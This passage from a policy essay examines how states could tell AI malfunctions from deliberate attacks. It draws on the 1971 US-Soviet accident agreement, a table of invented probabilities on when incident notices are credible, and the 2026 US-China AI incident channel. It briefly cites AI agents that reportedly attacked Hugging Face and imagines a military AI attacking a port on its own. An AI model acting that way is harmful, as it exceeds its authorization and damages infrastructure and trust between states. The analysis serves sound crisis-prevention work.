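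Laboratory experiments published by Nicholas Epley and colleagues in 2006 suggest one reason. The researchers asked members of groups competing for a limited resource to consider the other members' points of view. The participants then said that a smaller share would be fair for themselves, but they took more. Apparently, thinking about their competitors made them expect selfish behaviour and protect themselves against it. If B's ministers already believe that A wants to strangle B's trade, imagining A's thoughts may only make that plan more vivid.

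Even when perspective-taking calms people, it may only raise their threshold for concluding that an act was ordered. B's prime minister would then be less sure that A's leaders ordered the shutdown, but he would also be less sure that they ordered a real attack. The Chinese and American experiments dealt with how people see another state's motives and did not test whether participants could tell ordered acts from malfunctions.

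The usual instruction, to ask "how does A see this?", could also encourage analysts to see A's actions as centrally planned, because the question assumes that A has a single mind. B's analysts might do better to imagine particular people, such as a technician in A's cyber command loading files at the end of a long shift. No published trial seems to have compared the two instructions.

### The agreement of 1971

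None of these remedies gives B any new facts about what happened in A. A message from A might. On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, and most of it is about messages. Each side promised to do the following:

- guard against accidental and unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons
- notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war, and try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it
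- notify the other immediately if its warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, when this could create a risk of war
- announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction

For urgent messages they would use the hotline that they had set up in 1963.

The most important clause has never had a real test, because no nuclear weapon is known to have gone off by accident or without authorization. The closest case may have come in October 1986, when an explosion crippled K-219, a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles, in the Atlantic. Mikhail Gorbachev quickly told Ronald Reagan that there was no danger of a nuclear detonation. It is unclear whether either government regarded his message as a notice under the agreement.

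An American false alarm shows how a state can leave its rival uninformed. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live computers of the North American air defence command and made it look as though Soviet missiles were on their way. Officers soon realized that the attack was not real. Washington apparently did not notify Moscow under the agreement. It could have argued that the duty did not apply, since its sensors had detected nothing. After the press reported the alarm, Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to President Carter.

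Advance notice of missile launches became routine, and a 1988 agreement extended it to all launches of land-based and submarine-based strategic ballistic missiles. Such notices help a radar officer judge what a launch is, because he can compare what he sees with what the other side said it would do. But they have to reach him, and in 1995 Norway's notice of a research rocket launch had not reached the radar operators who detected the rocket.

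### When a message is worth believing

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that the incident at the port was a malfunction, and the two states have a channel for reporting AI incidents. How much B learns from a notice depends on how often innocent and guilty states each send one. The percentages here are again invented.

| | Innocent states that send a notice within an hour | Guilty states that do | Chance of malfunction after a notice | Chance of malfunction after silence |
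|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners know what their AI did, and lying is hard | 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% |
| Owners rarely know | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Owners know, but lying is easy | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |

A notice therefore helps only if the sender knows the truth and the receiver has a reason to believe the notice. OpenAI could not have known the truth in the week after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and a denial alone gives the receiver no reason to believe it.

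The first row also shows a drawback. Silence makes A look slightly guiltier, and half of the innocent states in that row are silent. The 1971 agreement partly avoided this problem by covering "unexplained" incidents, which a state could report before it understood them. An AI channel could likewise let A report that its system was behaving strangely before it knew why.

To give B a reason to believe it, A would have to do something that an attacker would not want to do. A could tell B how to block its system while the cranes were still running, or shut the system down within the hour and let B confirm that the traffic had stopped. An attacker who did either would lose most of what the attack was meant to achieve, but could make the same offer four days later and give up almost nothing. The 1971 duty to make a stray weapon harmless has a similar effect, because it requires something that a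 state intent on using the weapon would not do.

### The US–China channel

The channel that Washington and Beijing announced on 25 and 26 September 2026 has few such details so far. The American text calls it a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents involving "SI" (super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI), while the Chinese text uses the term "AI incidents". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who says the real questions are whether the text defines an incident and "who sits at each end". In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

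In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo says the channel would need both governments first to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home, and then to agree on when to notify each other. The first step is necessary because a government cannot pass on what its companies have not told it. 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the agenda for November's US-China AI talks, calls for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and for some consequence when a state does not comply. Penalties for failing to report would make honest notices more common but would do little to expose false ones.

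The receiver's side of the problem has had less attention. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times article, supports a hotline but says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway" if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure.

The channel's origins in economic diplomacy may matter too. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first AI dialogue in September, and that the two governments prepared for the next, which they set for 27 November, within their trade talks. Economic officials may not know what their countries' military hackers are doing. They could then sincerely report a malfunction because the generals had not told them about an order, much like the misinformed foreign ministries in Jervis's tenth hypothesis.

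The two countries' militaries have their own crisis line, which Beijing suspended in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, they agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made little use of it since. Their defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication. If the AI channel also closes during quarrels, it will be unavailable when a state in B's position is most suspicious. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Regular notices of minor faults could help create that habit, and would also give each side a better idea of how often the other's systems fail.

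When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

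Such a promise could make some malfunctions harder to report. If a state announced that its military AI had attacked a port on its own, it might be admitting that it had broken its leader's promise, so it would have more reason to keep quiet. A victim that believed the promise might then conclude that a human had approved the attack.
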